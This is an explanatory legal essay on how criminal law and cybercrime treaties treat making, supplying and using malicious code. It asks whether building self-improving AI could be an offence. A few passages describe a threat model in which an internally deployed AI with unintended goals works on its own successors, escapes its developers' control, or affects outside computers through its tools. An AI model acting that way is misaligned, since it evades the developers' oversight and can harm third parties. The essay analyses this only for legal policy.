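# Making and distributing dangerous AI: what the criminal law punishes, and whether developing self-improving systems could be a crime

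## How does criminal law separate making, sharing and using something dangerous?

Most serious crimes are harmful acts, such as killing someone or wrecking their computer. Some are earlier steps, such as making a tool for a later crime or giving it to someone else, and legislatures often set different rules for the maker, the supplier and the user of the same object. They have had decades to work out such rules for malicious code, which is software meant to damage, enter or take over computers without permission. In 2026, legislators proposed similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself and for superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability in most domains. Their bills would create development-stage offences, which a person commits by building or trying to build something, before anyone releases or uses it.

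### The act and the state of mind

An offence normally has two parts. The conduct element (*actus reus*) is what a person must do, and the mental element (*mens rea*) is what the person must intend, know or disregard while doing it. The conduct can be a preparatory step. The Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025), an overview of federal law for the US Congress, gives the example of counterfeiting. Under US federal law, making a plate that resembles a government printing plate is a separate crime from printing the money.

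The *Model Penal Code* defines both parts. It is a model statute approved in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars. It has no legal force of its own, but many US states have borrowed from it. Under the Code, a person is guilty only if they committed a voluntary act or failed to act where the law imposes a duty. Possession counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to get rid of it. Having a file on a disk can therefore be a crime, though merely having a plan in mind is not.

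The Code has four mental states, which the US Supreme Court listed in descending order of blame in *Borden v. United States* (2021). The judges used drivers to illustrate the first three. A driver who steers at a neighbour he hates acts with purpose, or intention. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going acts with knowledge, because he is practically certain he will hit the man, even though he would prefer a clear road. A driver who does 80 miles an hour through a neighbourhood and runs over a child is reckless, because he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence, the fourth, doesn't require awareness of the risk. A driver who never notices the school he is speeding past is negligent if his inattention falls far below the standard of a reasonable person.

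The lower two mental states matter most for people who build risky things, because they seldom want the harm. Legal systems define recklessness differently. English courts once convicted people of reckless damage even when they had never thought of the risk. The House of Lords ended that in *R v G* (2003). According to the case report in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, the defendant must have been aware of the risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances he knew of. Australian federal law requires awareness of a *substantial* risk, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on recklessness in common-law countries records. The word "substantial" could decide a case about a small chance of an enormous harm. A developer who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of disaster is plainly aware of a risk, but a court would still have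 to decide whether that risk is substantial. The Model Penal Code allows some flexibility, because a court applying it considers the nature of the risk as well as its degree.

A single offence can also require different mental states for different elements. In English law, a person who intentionally damages property by fire can be guilty of aggravated arson even if they were only reckless about endangering someone's life. A legislature could write an AI offence in the same way, requiring that the defendant know they are training a model but only be reckless about whether it will be of a forbidden kind. Where a statute specifies no mental state, the Model Penal Code's default is to require at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough.

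### From idea to harm

Between a first idea and an injury there are usually several stages, and different kinds of offence can attach at each.

| Stage | Kind of offence that can attach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Usually none, unless people agree to commit a crime (conspiracy) | Two people agree on a burglary |
| Building | Preparatory offence | Making a counterfeiter's plate |
| Possession | Possession offence, often with a further intent | Holding burglary tools, or drugs for sale |
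| Supply | Supply offence; assisting or encouraging crime | Giving resources for a terrorist attack |
| Use | Attempt; endangerment | Firing at a house to scare the person inside |
| Damage | Completed offence | The shot kills him |

Conspiracy, attempt, and assisting or encouraging crime are inchoate offences. Each is defined by reference to another crime, and a person can be guilty even if that other crime never happens. Conspiracy applies earliest. In England the agreement is itself the criminal act, and nobody has to do anything to carry it out, according to *Inchoate offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors. Some American conspiracy statutes also require an overt act, meaning a step toward carrying out the agreement. Either way, at least two people must agree on something that involves a crime. A team that agrees to build something commits no conspiracy if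 neither the building nor the planned use is an offence.

A preparatory offence is different because the legislature makes one step towards a later wrong a crime in itself, as with the plate or the burglary tools. Alonso Rimo (2021), in *Is prevention better than cure?*, describes an international trend towards punishing preparation, and attributes it largely to a wish to punish people for being dangerous rather than for the harm in their particular acts. People have long disputed whether that is fair.

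Endangerment offences punish people for creating a risk. Scots law has a broad one, culpable and reckless conduct, which can cover an act that puts others at risk of injury even if nobody is hurt. These offences suit cases in which the defendant had no criminal plan, but the prosecutor must prove an identifiable danger to other people.

### One programmer, five acts

Suppose a programmer writes a self-spreading program, one that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's permission. She may then do any of five things:

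Someone who has made something dangerous could (a) keep it offline on her own machine, (b) give it to a colleague for testing, (c) publish it, (d) sell it to a criminal, or (e) release it.

The code is identical in all five cases.

If she keeps it offline, she has built and possesses it but has affected no other computer. Only a preparatory or possession offence easily covers this, so her guilt depends on whether her country has such an offence and what intent it requires.

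A programmer who gives the program to a colleague has literally supplied it. But security researchers study such programs to defend against them, and the program may be dual-use, meaning that it can serve lawful testing as well as crime. If the colleague runs it on isolated machines with their owner's consent, there is ordinarily no crime for the programmer to assist. English law also provides a defence to the assisting offences for a person who acted reasonably in the circumstances she knew or reasonably believed to exist.

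Publication is harder to classify because a programmer makes the program available to anyone, rather than giving it to a particular person. Under England's Serious Crime Act 2007, it is an offence to do something capable of assisting crime while believing that a crime, or one or more of several possible crimes, will follow. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that suspicion does not amount to belief, even when the defendant also deliberately ignored the facts. A programmer who only thinks that someone might misuse her code probably does not commit this offence, but one who publishes it on a forum where members are planning an attack probably does.

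The mental element is much easier to prove when the program is sold to a criminal, but when the seller becomes liable depends on the country. In England, she can be guilty of the assisting offence as soon as she hands the program over, whatever the buyer does next. In the United States, she is liable for aiding and abetting only if the buyer goes on to commit or attempt a crime. If she and the buyer agreed on the attack, prosecutors in either country can charge her with conspiracy.

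Releasing the program counts as using it. If it spreads and does damage, she faces a charge for the completed offence. If it fails because the target machines were already patched, she may still be guilty of attempt, since under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* it is no defence that the facts made the crime impossible. American courts generally take the same view of factual impossibility.

### Why building alone is rarely an attempt

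A programmer who writes such a program and keeps it usually has not even attempted a computer crime, for two reasons.

One limit on attempt is how close the defendant must come to committing the offence. The English Act requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In the leading case, *R v Geddes* (1996), a man was found in the toilets of a school to which he had no connection. LawTeacher's *R v Geddes* (2019) recounts that he left behind a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape. He was convicted of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because his trespass and the contents of the rucksack were insufficient evidence, according to a summary by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. Following the case, English prosecutors ask whether the defendant had actually tried to commit the crime, or had only got ready, put himself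 in position or equipped himself. Someone who writes a program and stores it has, at most, equipped themselves to commit a crime.

To convict someone of an attempt, American courts require a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the defendant's intent. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Attempt*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, requires an act that shows unequivocally that the crime will take place unless independent circumstances interrupt it. In a 2023 case, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reviewed four earlier cases on the substantial step. All the defendants had finished planning and had the means to act, and in three of the four cases the crime was a day or less away. A program that has sat on a disk for a year with no target is very different from those cases.

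The other reason is that an attempt requires an intention to commit the crime, even where recklessness is enough for the completed offence. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of criminal damage, which a person can commit recklessly but can attempt only with intent. (Recklessness about surrounding circumstances is sometimes enough for an attempt, as with the danger to life in attempted aggravated arson.) A programmer who writes the program out of curiosity, knowing that it could escape, may be reckless, but she is not attempting a crime.

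These limits are less firm in the United States than in England. Under Connecticut's statute, a court may not dismiss possession of materials specially designed for the crime as insufficient if it strongly corroborates a criminal purpose. A prosecutor there who had the programmer's finished code and messages naming the company she meant to attack could plausibly take the case to a jury. The Congressional Research Service also finds that courts will see a substantial step earlier when the intended crime is more serious. That could matter a good deal for catastrophic harms, but it relaxes only the requirement that the defendant come close to completing the crime. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant meant to commit a crime.

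A legislature that wants to punish the lone author therefore has to make the earlier step an offence in itself. Attempt liability would then start earlier too. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), a case about support for terrorist organisations, a federal appeals court held that a substantial step towards giving support need not be planned to end in terrorist harm, because the support was itself the crime. The same reasoning would apply to an offence of developing dangerous AI. In England, if the offence were serious enough for trial by jury, trying to build the forbidden system would normally be a crime automatically. US federal law has no general attempt statute, so Congress would have to cover attempts expressly in the new offence.

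### How AI changes the order of the stages

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model does well at the tasks the developer has chosen. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Much of the surrounding work, such as writing code, designing experiments and testing the results, is also done at a computer, and developers already give part of it to AI systems. Automated AI research and development means that AI systems do a substantial part of this work. Self-improving AI goes further, because the system improves itself or builds a better successor with little human direction, and the successor can then do the same. A model that plans and runs the training of the next model would qualify, even if it doesn't rewrite its own code while running.

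Internal deployment means using a system inside the developer's own organisation before any release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and maybe only, inside the companies that build them. It argues that research talent is among an AI company's scarcest resources, so a model that can do researchers' work speeds up the next model. A company that keeps the model to itself gets this benefit while avoiding the attention of competitors and outside overseers. This is only a forecast, and a company that needs revenue also has reasons to release early. But if Apollo Research is right, a system with goals its developers never intended could be working on its own successors before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

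The programmer can finish writing her self-spreading program without running it, and it does nothing until somebody runs it. An AI model, however, has to run in order to be trained and tested. Developers often test it as an agent, giving it tools to write and execute code, browse the web or send messages. Through those tools, it can affect other people's computers while it is still under development. Developers can keep building and use further apart by cutting the test machines off from outside networks. This is harder once the system is deployed internally, because a model that does research needs access to the company's own code and computers. When its work is to build the next model, using one system and building another are the same activity.

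An AI system can be used before it is finished, and it can cause damage before it is supplied to anyone, or without ever being supplied. An offence of supplying dangerous systems would not cover a company that never releases one. Attempt would rarely apply, because the company's staff would not normally be trying to commit a crime. The system could also cause harm through an act that nobody at the company chose. The human acts would be starting a training run or giving a model access to a network, and the mental element would depend on what the people responsible knew at that moment about what the system might do.

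## What do international treaties require states to punish?

Treaties commit governments to creating offences that can cover a programmer who writes malicious code and keeps it to herself. Prosecutors rely on the resulting national laws, not on the treaties themselves. Governments want those laws to match because extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and because offenders could otherwise move to wherever the rules are weakest.

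The main treaty on computer crime is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature in November 2001. Countries outside Europe can join, as the United States has. Article 6, "Misuse of devices", is the provision on tools. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) contains its text, along with the rest of the treaty, its protocols and guidance. The Council's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) explains the drafters' reasoning and is good evidence of what they meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

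### What Article 6 covers

Article 6 covers producing, selling, procuring for use, importing, distributing or otherwise making available a hacking tool. The drafters used "distribution" to mean actively sending the tool to others. They used "making available" to mean putting it online for others to use, and they wanted this to include compiling links to such tools. The same conditions apply to producing a tool as to selling one.

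A separate paragraph covers possession. A state may make possession a crime only when a person holds several items, because the drafters thought the number of items helped to prove criminal intent. This makes more sense for passwords than for programs, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for holding ten thousand strangers' passwords, while anyone can copy a program as often as they like.

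The tool can be a device or a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing any of four offences: illegally accessing a computer, intercepting private transmissions of data, damaging data, and seriously hindering a computer system. The drafters give viruses as one example. Article 6 also covers passwords and access codes, which don't have to be designed for crime, since a stolen password is the same one its owner uses legitimately.

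The mental element is much narrower. To be guilty, a person must act intentionally and "without right", which roughly means without legal authority, consent or another recognised justification. They must also intend that someone use the tool to commit one of the four offences. The drafters left the meaning of "intentionally" to national law, but they described this second requirement as specific, direct intent, so recklessness is not enough.

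If the programmer writes her self-spreading program out of curiosity, the treaty does not require her country to punish her, because she doesn't intend anyone to use it, even though its main function is to alter other people's computers. The treaty does require punishment if she writes it for a criminal customer, even if she doesn't plan to run it herself and the customer never collects it.

The treaty requires less while she is still writing the program. States must punish attempts to damage data or hinder a system unless they opt out, but they have no duty to punish attempts at the Article 6 offence. If police arrest her with the program half written, her country may have no offence to charge her with and still comply with the treaty.

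Article 12 also requires states to ensure that a company can be held liable when one of its leaders commits a listed offence for its benefit, or when poor supervision allows an employee to do so. This liability can be civil or administrative instead of criminal. Poor supervision is a much lower standard than intent, but the company is liable only if somebody there has committed the offence with the intent that Article 6 requires.

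### Why the drafters chose "primarily"

The drafters wanted the law to act "at the source", before any attack takes place, because they reasoned that hackers' need for tools encourages a black market in making and distributing them. They had precedents in European rules against devices for watching pay television without paying, and in the 1929 Geneva Convention on counterfeit currency. The 1929 treaty covers the fraudulent making or obtaining of instruments "peculiarly adapted" for counterfeiting, such as a printing plate.

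The drafters debated at length which tools to include. One proposal was to cover only tools designed exclusively or specifically for crime. This would have protected dual-use tools, but they feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool was designed that way. A defendant would only have to point to one plausible lawful use.

The drafters also rejected a proposal to cover every tool, including those made and sold lawfully, and to rely on the defendant's intent alone. They noted that counterfeiting law did not go that far. Under the proposed rule, the offence could cover an ordinary laptop if its owner had a criminal plan, even though the laptop itself would be no evidence of the plan.

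The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise. It sets an objective test of the tool, which the prosecutor must satisfy as well as proving intent. The drafters expected this test alone to usually exclude dual-use tools.

That expectation looks optimistic. The drafters' own example of a legitimate tool is a "cracking-device" that a company builds to test its products, and a thief could use much the same code. A court will often be unable to tell from the code alone what a program is primarily for, so it would have to consider how the author advertised the program, who the customers were, and perhaps whether the program hides from antivirus software. The comparison with counterfeiting is also weaker than it seems, because a banknote plate has almost no lawful use outside an official printing works, whereas security companies routinely write attack programs.

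The word "adapted" extends the test to someone who takes a lawful testing tool and alters it for crime.

Article 6 also expressly exempts people who make, supply or possess a tool for some purpose other than committing a listed offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This adds little, because a person with a lawful purpose lacks the specific intent anyway, but it may reassure security companies. The exemption limits only what the treaty requires states to punish. The drafters described their list of offences as a minimum, so a legislature can go further and, for example, punish people who make such tools recklessly.

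### How a state can decline most of Article 6

States can also punish much less, because paragraph 3 of Article 6 lets them join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of some part of a treaty. A state can reserve the right not to apply the offence, but it must still apply it to selling, distributing or otherwise making available passwords and similar access data.

A state that uses the whole reservation need not punish anyone for writing or possessing a virus, or for selling one unless the seller is helping with another crime. A state can also use only part of the reservation, as the United States did. A country could, for example, punish people who supply malicious code but not those who write it. The drafters explained that governments disagreed about whether the offence was needed for every kind of computer crime.

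By default, the treaty treats making and distributing alike, but any state can opt out of this rule. The only duty that every party must accept concerns supply, and it doesn't cover programs. This works against the treaty's own aims. If one country punishes writing malicious code and another has opted out, the conduct may not be a crime in both, which makes extradition for it difficult.

### The European Union and United Nations versions

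The European Union (EU) closed most of this gap for its own members. Article 7 of Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, uses nearly the same list of acts, the same "designed or adapted primarily" test and the same requirement of criminal intent. The directive binds every member state except Denmark and gives them no option to decline the offence. Their national law must therefore make it a crime to produce such a program with the required intent, at least in cases that are not minor. The maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison.

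The directive leaves out possession, but it covers producing a program and procuring it for use, so it still applies to a person who wrote the program or downloaded it in order to use it. The omission mainly affects cases in which police find a program on a disk and can't prove how it got there.

The United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted a worldwide treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), Article 11 follows Article 6 of the Budapest Convention almost word for word, including the testing exemption and the reservation. It mainly adds "obtaining" a tool to the list of acts that states must punish.

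| | Budapest Convention, Article 6 | EU directive, Article 7 | UN convention, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a tool | Covered | Covered, except minor cases | Covered |
| Supplying a tool | Covered | Covered, except minor cases | Covered |
| Possessing a tool | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Intent that someone use it for a listed crime | Required | Required | Required |
| Can a state opt out? | Yes, except for supplying passwords and access data | No | Yes, except for supplying passwords and access data |
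| Must states punish attempts to make a tool? | No | No | No |
| In force? | Yes, since 2004 | Yes, since 2013 | No |

The UN convention expressly allows states to punish attempts at any of its offences and "preparation" for them. Making a hacking tool is already a preparatory offence, so a state could use this option to punish people for preparing to make one.

Azerbaijan's reservation makes a large change in the other direction, turning an offence of preparation into an offence of causing damage. According to Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, Azerbaijan will treat minor acts under Article 11 as non-criminal violations and will impose criminal liability only where the acts result in serious harm. The reservation does not cover supplying passwords and access data, which it is not allowed to cover. On this reading,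 the author of a program that has never left their computer commits no crime, because the program has harmed nobody.

### Who has joined the UN convention

The convention is not in force. As of 4 December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The convention is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to the depositary's record (United Nations, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*). Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members have signed, but the United States has not.

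More states are moving toward ratification, though slowly. Nicaragua's parliament approved the convention unanimously, according to ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026), but a ratification counts only once the government deposits it with the UN. Russia, which first proposed the convention, planned to submit it to parliament by the end of 2026 and to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’*.

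### Does the UN convention protect security researchers?

Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, along with many security researchers, pressed negotiators to protect good-faith research expressly. The final text mentions security researchers only in Article 53, in a list of preventive measures that states "may" adopt. One measure, which would offer little help to a researcher facing prosecution, is to recognise the contributions of researchers whose sole aim is to improve security, to the extent that domestic law permits their work.

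The testing exemption in Article 11 is stronger, but it may not protect a researcher who tests a system without permission. States must criminalise intentional access to a computer without right, and may choose whether to require dishonest or criminal intent as well. UNODC's *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024), by the chair of the negotiations, record a dispute over the wording of that extra intent, but it remained optional. In a country that does not require it, a researcher who enters a stranger's system without permission, meaning only to report its flaws, could be guilty of illegal access. If she wrote a program to do this, she also intended it to be used for a listed offence, and the example of "authorized" testing doesn't help her because nobody authorised the test. The Budapest Convention has the same weakness, so the complaint is that negotiators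 copied a 2001 text without fixing it.

Researchers may also find it hard to raise such cases later. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on how outside organisations may take part in the conference that will oversee the convention. One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, which could stop a researchers' group from complaining about a specific prosecution at the conference.

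### Proposals to add AI offences

Some governments already want a protocol, a further treaty that would add offences to the convention. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. China has proposed an offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI. It has also proposed that companies providing technical support, advertising or payment services could be liable if they knew or *should have known* that criminals were using those services. The "should have known" standard is close to negligence and far below the direct intent that Article 11 requires for toolmakers. Russia's draft includes the criminal use of AI.

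Both countries' AI offences, as Anjum and Abdalla describe them, concern what people do with AI and would not punish building a dangerous system. The two critics also doubt that new offences are necessary, because the convention's technologically neutral wording already applies to someone who commits a listed crime with AI. The United Kingdom wants states to show first that neither the convention nor any other international agreement covers the conduct. That would be difficult to show for hacking with AI. Building a system that might later escape its developers' control is a more plausible gap, since Article 11 applies only to people who intend a crime.

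## Can someone be convicted in the United States for writing malware?

US federal law has no general offence of writing malicious code. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention would normally require one, but when the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it reserved the right, as the treaty allows, not to apply the article to tools designed primarily to damage data or hinder computer systems. Those tools include most viruses and the programmer's self-spreading program. The reservation doesn't cover tools for illegally accessing computers or intercepting communications, so the treaty still requires the United States to punish people who make those with criminal intent.

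People who write malicious code can go to prison, but prosecutors usually have to prove that the author did more than write it, such as agreeing with a customer on an attack. The main exception is a 1968 law against wiretapping equipment, which punishes people just for making it.

### Why the main hacking law doesn't cover writing

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law on computer crime. Its provision on malicious code, section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and as a result intentionally causes damage to a protected computer without authorisation. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

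A programmer who writes malware and only stores it has not transmitted it or damaged anything. The Act also covers attempts, but finishing a program without a target is unlikely to count as one.

The Act works much better against people who attack computers than against people who lose control of what they have built, so she may escape liability under it even when her program does real harm. Suppose she tests it on a machine she carelessly believes is cut off from the internet, and it gets out. She intended no damage, so section 1030(a)(5)(A) does not apply. A neighbouring provision punishes reckless damage, but only when the person intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, and she never meant to enter anyone else's machine.

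Prosecutors can charge some malware writers under the general rules on joint crime. If a programmer and a customer agree to attack a company, writing the first file could be the overt act that completes a conspiracy, even if writing it is not a crime by itself. Aiding and abetting can apply only once someone attempts the attack.

### The wiretapping law that punishes manufacture

Section 2512 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who intentionally makes, assembles, possesses, sells or advertises a device, knowing or having reason to know that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

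In one respect this is stricter than Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, because a maker can be guilty without wanting anyone to use the device, as long as they had reason to know what its design was mainly useful for, a standard close to negligence.

The design test keeps the offence narrow. In *United States v. Schweihs* (1978), which a later opinion in *United States v. Herring* quotes, a federal appeals court held that Congress had deliberately excluded ordinary electronic equipment, even if someone could use it for spying. Even a device built specifically for eavesdropping is lawful under the section if its design doesn't make it primarily useful for that purpose. An ordinary tape recorder remains legal even if a spy has it, though the spy may be guilty of another offence.

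The offence also requires that the maker know, or have reason to know, that the device or some component of it has moved or will move through the mail or in interstate or foreign commerce. An author who never shares her program could argue that it has not moved in any of these ways. A prosecutor might answer that a component has, because she built the program with code downloaded from another state.

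The section has exceptions for communications companies and for people working under government contracts, but none for independent security researchers, who have to rely on the design test.

The programmer's original program only copies itself, so section 2512 does not cover it. If she rewrites it mainly to capture people's private messages as they send them, finishing it may be a federal crime. The section would not cover writing a program that wipes a hospital's records, even though that program could do far more harm.

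### The Hutchins case

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for finding the "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry, a North Korean program spreading around the world. In August, FBI agents arrested him at Las Vegas airport on his way home from a hackers' conference. The charges concerned Kronos, a program for stealing banking details, which he had allegedly written some years earlier.

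The Justice Department (2017) charged Hutchins and an alleged accomplice with six counts, including conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, aiding and abetting a violation of it, and three counts under section 2512. The accomplice had allegedly taken the lead in selling Kronos.

Orin Kerr, then a law professor at George Washington University, called the government's theory "fairly aggressive" in an analysis excerpted in Slashdot's *The Kronos Indictment*. As he read the conspiracy count, the government was treating the sale of the program as the act that damaged computers. He had never seen section 1030(a)(5)(A) used that way.

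Causation and intent are both difficult to prove against someone who sells malware. When Hutchins's accomplice sent Kronos to a buyer, the buyer wanted it, and the transmission harmed nobody. Damage would come only if the buyer later sent it to victims. A seller who has already been paid may not care whether that happens, which is different from intending it. Still, a seller of banking malware would probably have some idea what customers wanted it for, and a jury could infer a good deal about the seller's intent from the product and its advertisements.

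Hutchins's lawyers made a related argument in a filing quoted in emptywheel's *After Reiterating Orin Kerr's Arguments* (2018). They pointed out that the word "malware" does not appear in the Act, which concerns what a person uses software to do.

In June 2018 prosecutors replaced the indictment with a longer, ten-count one that added a second program, UPAS Kit, and charges of fraud conspiracy and lying to the FBI. Hutchins asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin to dismiss it. Judge J.P. Stadtmueller refused in 2019, and two of his rulings favour prosecutors who want to charge people for writing malware.

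The defence argued that Kronos did not cause damage because it only copied data and left the original intact. The judge held that stealing sensitive data counts as damage because it impairs the data's integrity. His reasoning, which relied partly on a dictionary definition of "exfiltrate", is open to doubt because copying a file does not change it. He also held that the indictment sufficiently alleged intent by describing the programs as malicious code "intended to damage a computer", though prosecutors would still have had to prove that intent at trial.

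Stadtmueller also ruled that software can be a "device" under the wiretapping law. Kerr had raised this as an open issue, and an earlier court in Ohio had said that software can't intercept anything until someone installs it on a computer. Stadtmueller replied that a computer can't intercept anything without software either. Most courts that had considered the point leaned the same way. If other judges agree, section 2512 covers people who write spyware as well as people who build hidden microphones.

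Stadtmueller left the hardest part of the case, intent and causation, for trial, but no trial took place because Hutchins pleaded guilty to two counts in May 2019. The Justice Department's *Marcus Hutchins Pleads Guilty to Creating and Distributing the Kronos Banking Trojan* (2019) lists the counts as conspiracy to commit computer fraud and advertising an interception device. Despite that title, creating malware was not itself the offence in either count. The charges had cited the clause of section 2512 that covers manufacture, but Hutchins was convicted under the clause on advertising.

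He admitted writing both programs, updating the code as needed and sharing the profits with an accomplice known as "Vinny". Their advertisements on criminal forums had promoted the programs' ability to steal information and avoid antivirus software. Under the Justice Department's *Plea Agreement* (2019), prosecutors dropped the other eight counts and Hutchins gave up his right to appeal, so no higher court decided whether selling malware can count as damaging a computer. The case also did not settle whether writing malware is protected speech, which is how Krebs on Security (2019) described it.

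Hutchins faced up to five years in prison on each count. In July 2019 Judge Stadtmueller sentenced him to time served and a year of supervised release. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the judge said WannaCry was far more damaging than the malware Hutchins had written. Moreno (2019) reported in *No prison for British cyber expert in malware case* that the judge also credited Hutchins with having "turned the corner" before the case began.

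### The Huddleston case

Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, received a much harsher sentence. He wrote NanoCore, a program that lets its user control another computer remotely, and sold it for $25. Customers used it to steal passwords and messages and to switch on victims' webcams. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison for aiding and abetting computer intrusions, according to the Justice Department's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018).

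Huddleston's customers had used NanoCore to infect, or try to infect, tens of thousands of machines. Because the customers had committed the intrusions, prosecutors didn't have to argue that the sale itself damaged a computer. Huddleston also ran a licensing service, Net Seal, and used it to help another malware author supply 3,000 people, who infected 16,000 computers.

The harder issue would have been Huddleston's intent. Technical support staff use remote-control programs every day, so a seller can plausibly say that he sold a dual-use tool that some buyers abused. Huddleston gave up that defence when he admitted that he intended his products for malicious use. The Hacker News (2018) called the case a rare example of US prosecutors charging someone for developing malware instead of using it. But he, too, had sold what he developed, and he also pleaded guilty, so no appeals court reviewed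 the prosecutors' theory.

If the programmer publishes her program with a note on how to defend against it, the Huddleston case poses little threat to her. Someone may well use the code in an attack, but prosecutors would have to prove that she meant to help. If she sells it on a criminal forum and answers customers' questions about avoiding detection, prosecutors would have much of the evidence they need.

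### Do any states punish creation alone?

State computer crime laws often punish releasing malicious code. California, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer. A few states also punish conduct before release, but those that come closest to punishing creation do so by criminalizing possession, and they still require a further intent.

Pennsylvania punishes distributing a program that is designed to disrupt or damage computers, or is merely capable of doing so, and possessing one with intent to distribute it. The wording is broad enough that it might cover a programmer who gives her code to a colleague for testing. Michigan and Maryland punish possessing ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until they pay, with intent to use it without authorisation.

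Someone who writes malware also possesses it, so these laws can apply before she uses or shares it. They do not apply to someone who wrote it out of curiosity and plans to do nothing with it.

| Law | What it punishes | Is the programmer guilty if she keeps her program offline? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code and intentionally causing damage | No |
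| Federal conspiracy | Agreeing on a crime, once someone acts on the plan | Only if she has agreed on an attack with someone |
| Federal aiding and abetting | Intentionally helping a crime that someone commits or attempts | No |
| Section 2512 | Making or possessing a device primarily useful for secret interception | Not unless she redesigns it mainly for interception |
| Pennsylvania | Distributing a disruptive program, or possessing one with intent to distribute it | Only if she intends to distribute it |
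| Michigan and Maryland | Possessing ransomware with intent to use it | No, because it isn't ransomware |

### What prosecutors say they will not charge

Justice Department policy gives authors and researchers some protection. In May 2022 the department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people doing good-faith security research. The policy covers accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, when the researcher uses the findings mainly to improve security. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

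This policy helps researchers who test systems without permission, whom the treaties don't protect. But it is an instruction to prosecutors, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. It also doesn't cover section 2512 or bind state prosecutors.

The department made a broader statement about authors in August 2025, when Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, told a cryptocurrency conference that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks at the American Innovation Project Summit*). He added that aiding and abetting and conspiracy both require specific intent, so a developer who contributes to an open-source project without meaning to assist a crime is not liable. He also said that developers of neutral tools generally should not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them.

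Most of this restates existing law. A lone author who writes code with ill intent, even as part of a criminal plan, may still have committed no federal crime. Bitcoin Magazine's *Curb Your Enthusiasm* argued the same day that the speech changed very little. Galeotti did announce one firm limit. Prosecutors would not bring certain new charges of unlicensed money transmission against third parties over software that is truly decentralised, runs only peer-to-peer transactions and leaves users in control of their assets.

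The Block's *'Writing code without ill intent is not a crime,' says US DOJ official* (2025) connected Galeotti's speech to a verdict earlier that month in the Tornado Cash case, which he hadn't mentioned. Tornado Cash mixes cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace it. Prosecutors alleged that its co-founder Roman Storm knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. A jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on two more serious counts, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions.

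Prosecutors continued the case after the speech, asking in March 2026 for an October retrial on both undecided counts, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. This is consistent with Galeotti's promise to keep prosecuting money laundering and sanctions evasion. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn his conviction and acquit him on the other counts. She heard arguments in April 2026 but did not rule that day, as Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports.

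Storm's lawyers argued at the hearing that he had maintained a lawful service for ordinary people, and that this did not make him an accomplice of the criminals who also used it. Prosecutors replied that he had helped with the laundering and profited from it. Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, objected that under the prosecutors' theory, lawful work on a tool could become a crime once enough criminals used it, and that nobody could say how many that would be.

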